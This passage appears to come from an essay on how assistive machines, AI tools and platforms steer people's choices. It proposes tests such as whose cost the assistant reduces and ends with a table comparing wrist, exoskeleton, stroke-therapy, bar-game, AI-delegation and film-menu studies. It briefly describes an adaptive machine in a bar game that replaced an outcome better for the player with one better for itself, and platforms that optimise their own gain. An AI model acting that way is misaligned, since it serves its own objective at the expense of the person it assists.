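Exploration therefore takes effort and is sometimes impossible. A walker may use only a little extra energy, but a stroke patient must work hard for two weeks, and nobody can try out having a child. The assistant also usually decides which alternatives to offer. The wrist experiment showed that even fair experience of both options doesn't guarantee a good result.

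One test, inferred from the bar game, is whose cost the assistant reduces. It is most useful when the two sides' costs conflict. An assistant that reduces only its own cost can still be helpful, as the machine was when it used gradient descent. The machine's aim became a problem when it replaced an outcome better for the player with one better for itself.

A kind assistant can also override someone. In an example from the Encyclopedia's entry, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Renzo argues that Irving is still imposing an end on her, even though the end is her own. Irving may well be right to do it, but helping her without manipulation would have been better.

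This test also requires knowing both costs. Companies may not reveal what their systems optimise, and the assistant's own estimate of the person's cost may be unreliable, as the wrist robot's estimate seems to have been.

In the table below, "model" marks answers that come from equations or simulations. Only the wrist and walking experiments answer all four questions with data from real people, and their participants had little at stake.

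| Case | Would another order lead elsewhere? | Does the person stay after release? | Experience of the alternatives? | Whose cost does the assistant reduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist task | Yes, in the next few trials; long run not measured | Yes, for three trials; later days not measured | Yes, both solutions | Neither side's; the forced starts served the research |
| Walking with an exoskeleton | At first; no detectable difference after all four tempos | Yes when the metronome stops; no when the device is off | Yes, through guided exploration | The walker's energy use |
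| Stroke therapy | Not measured | Often, for a year or longer | Yes, of both arms | The patient's |
| Bar game with an adjusting rule | No, from two starting rules | Not measured; no in theory | Of every cursor position, but players couldn't choose the rule | The machine's |
| Delegating to AI | Yes (model); not measured in people | Lost skill slowly returns (model); mixed results in people | People see only current results (model) | The person's immediate errors; the provider's gain not measured |
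| Limited options: fire game | Not measured | Not measured | Partly; each player's games had different limits | The player's, by the game's score |
| Limited options: film menus | Yes, for a time (model) | For a long time, but not permanently (model) | Only of what the platform shows (model) | The platform's (model) |
| Changing preferences: pricing a noise | Yes, within a session | Not measured after the session | Of the noise, but each person had only one first price | Neither side's; the anchors served the research |
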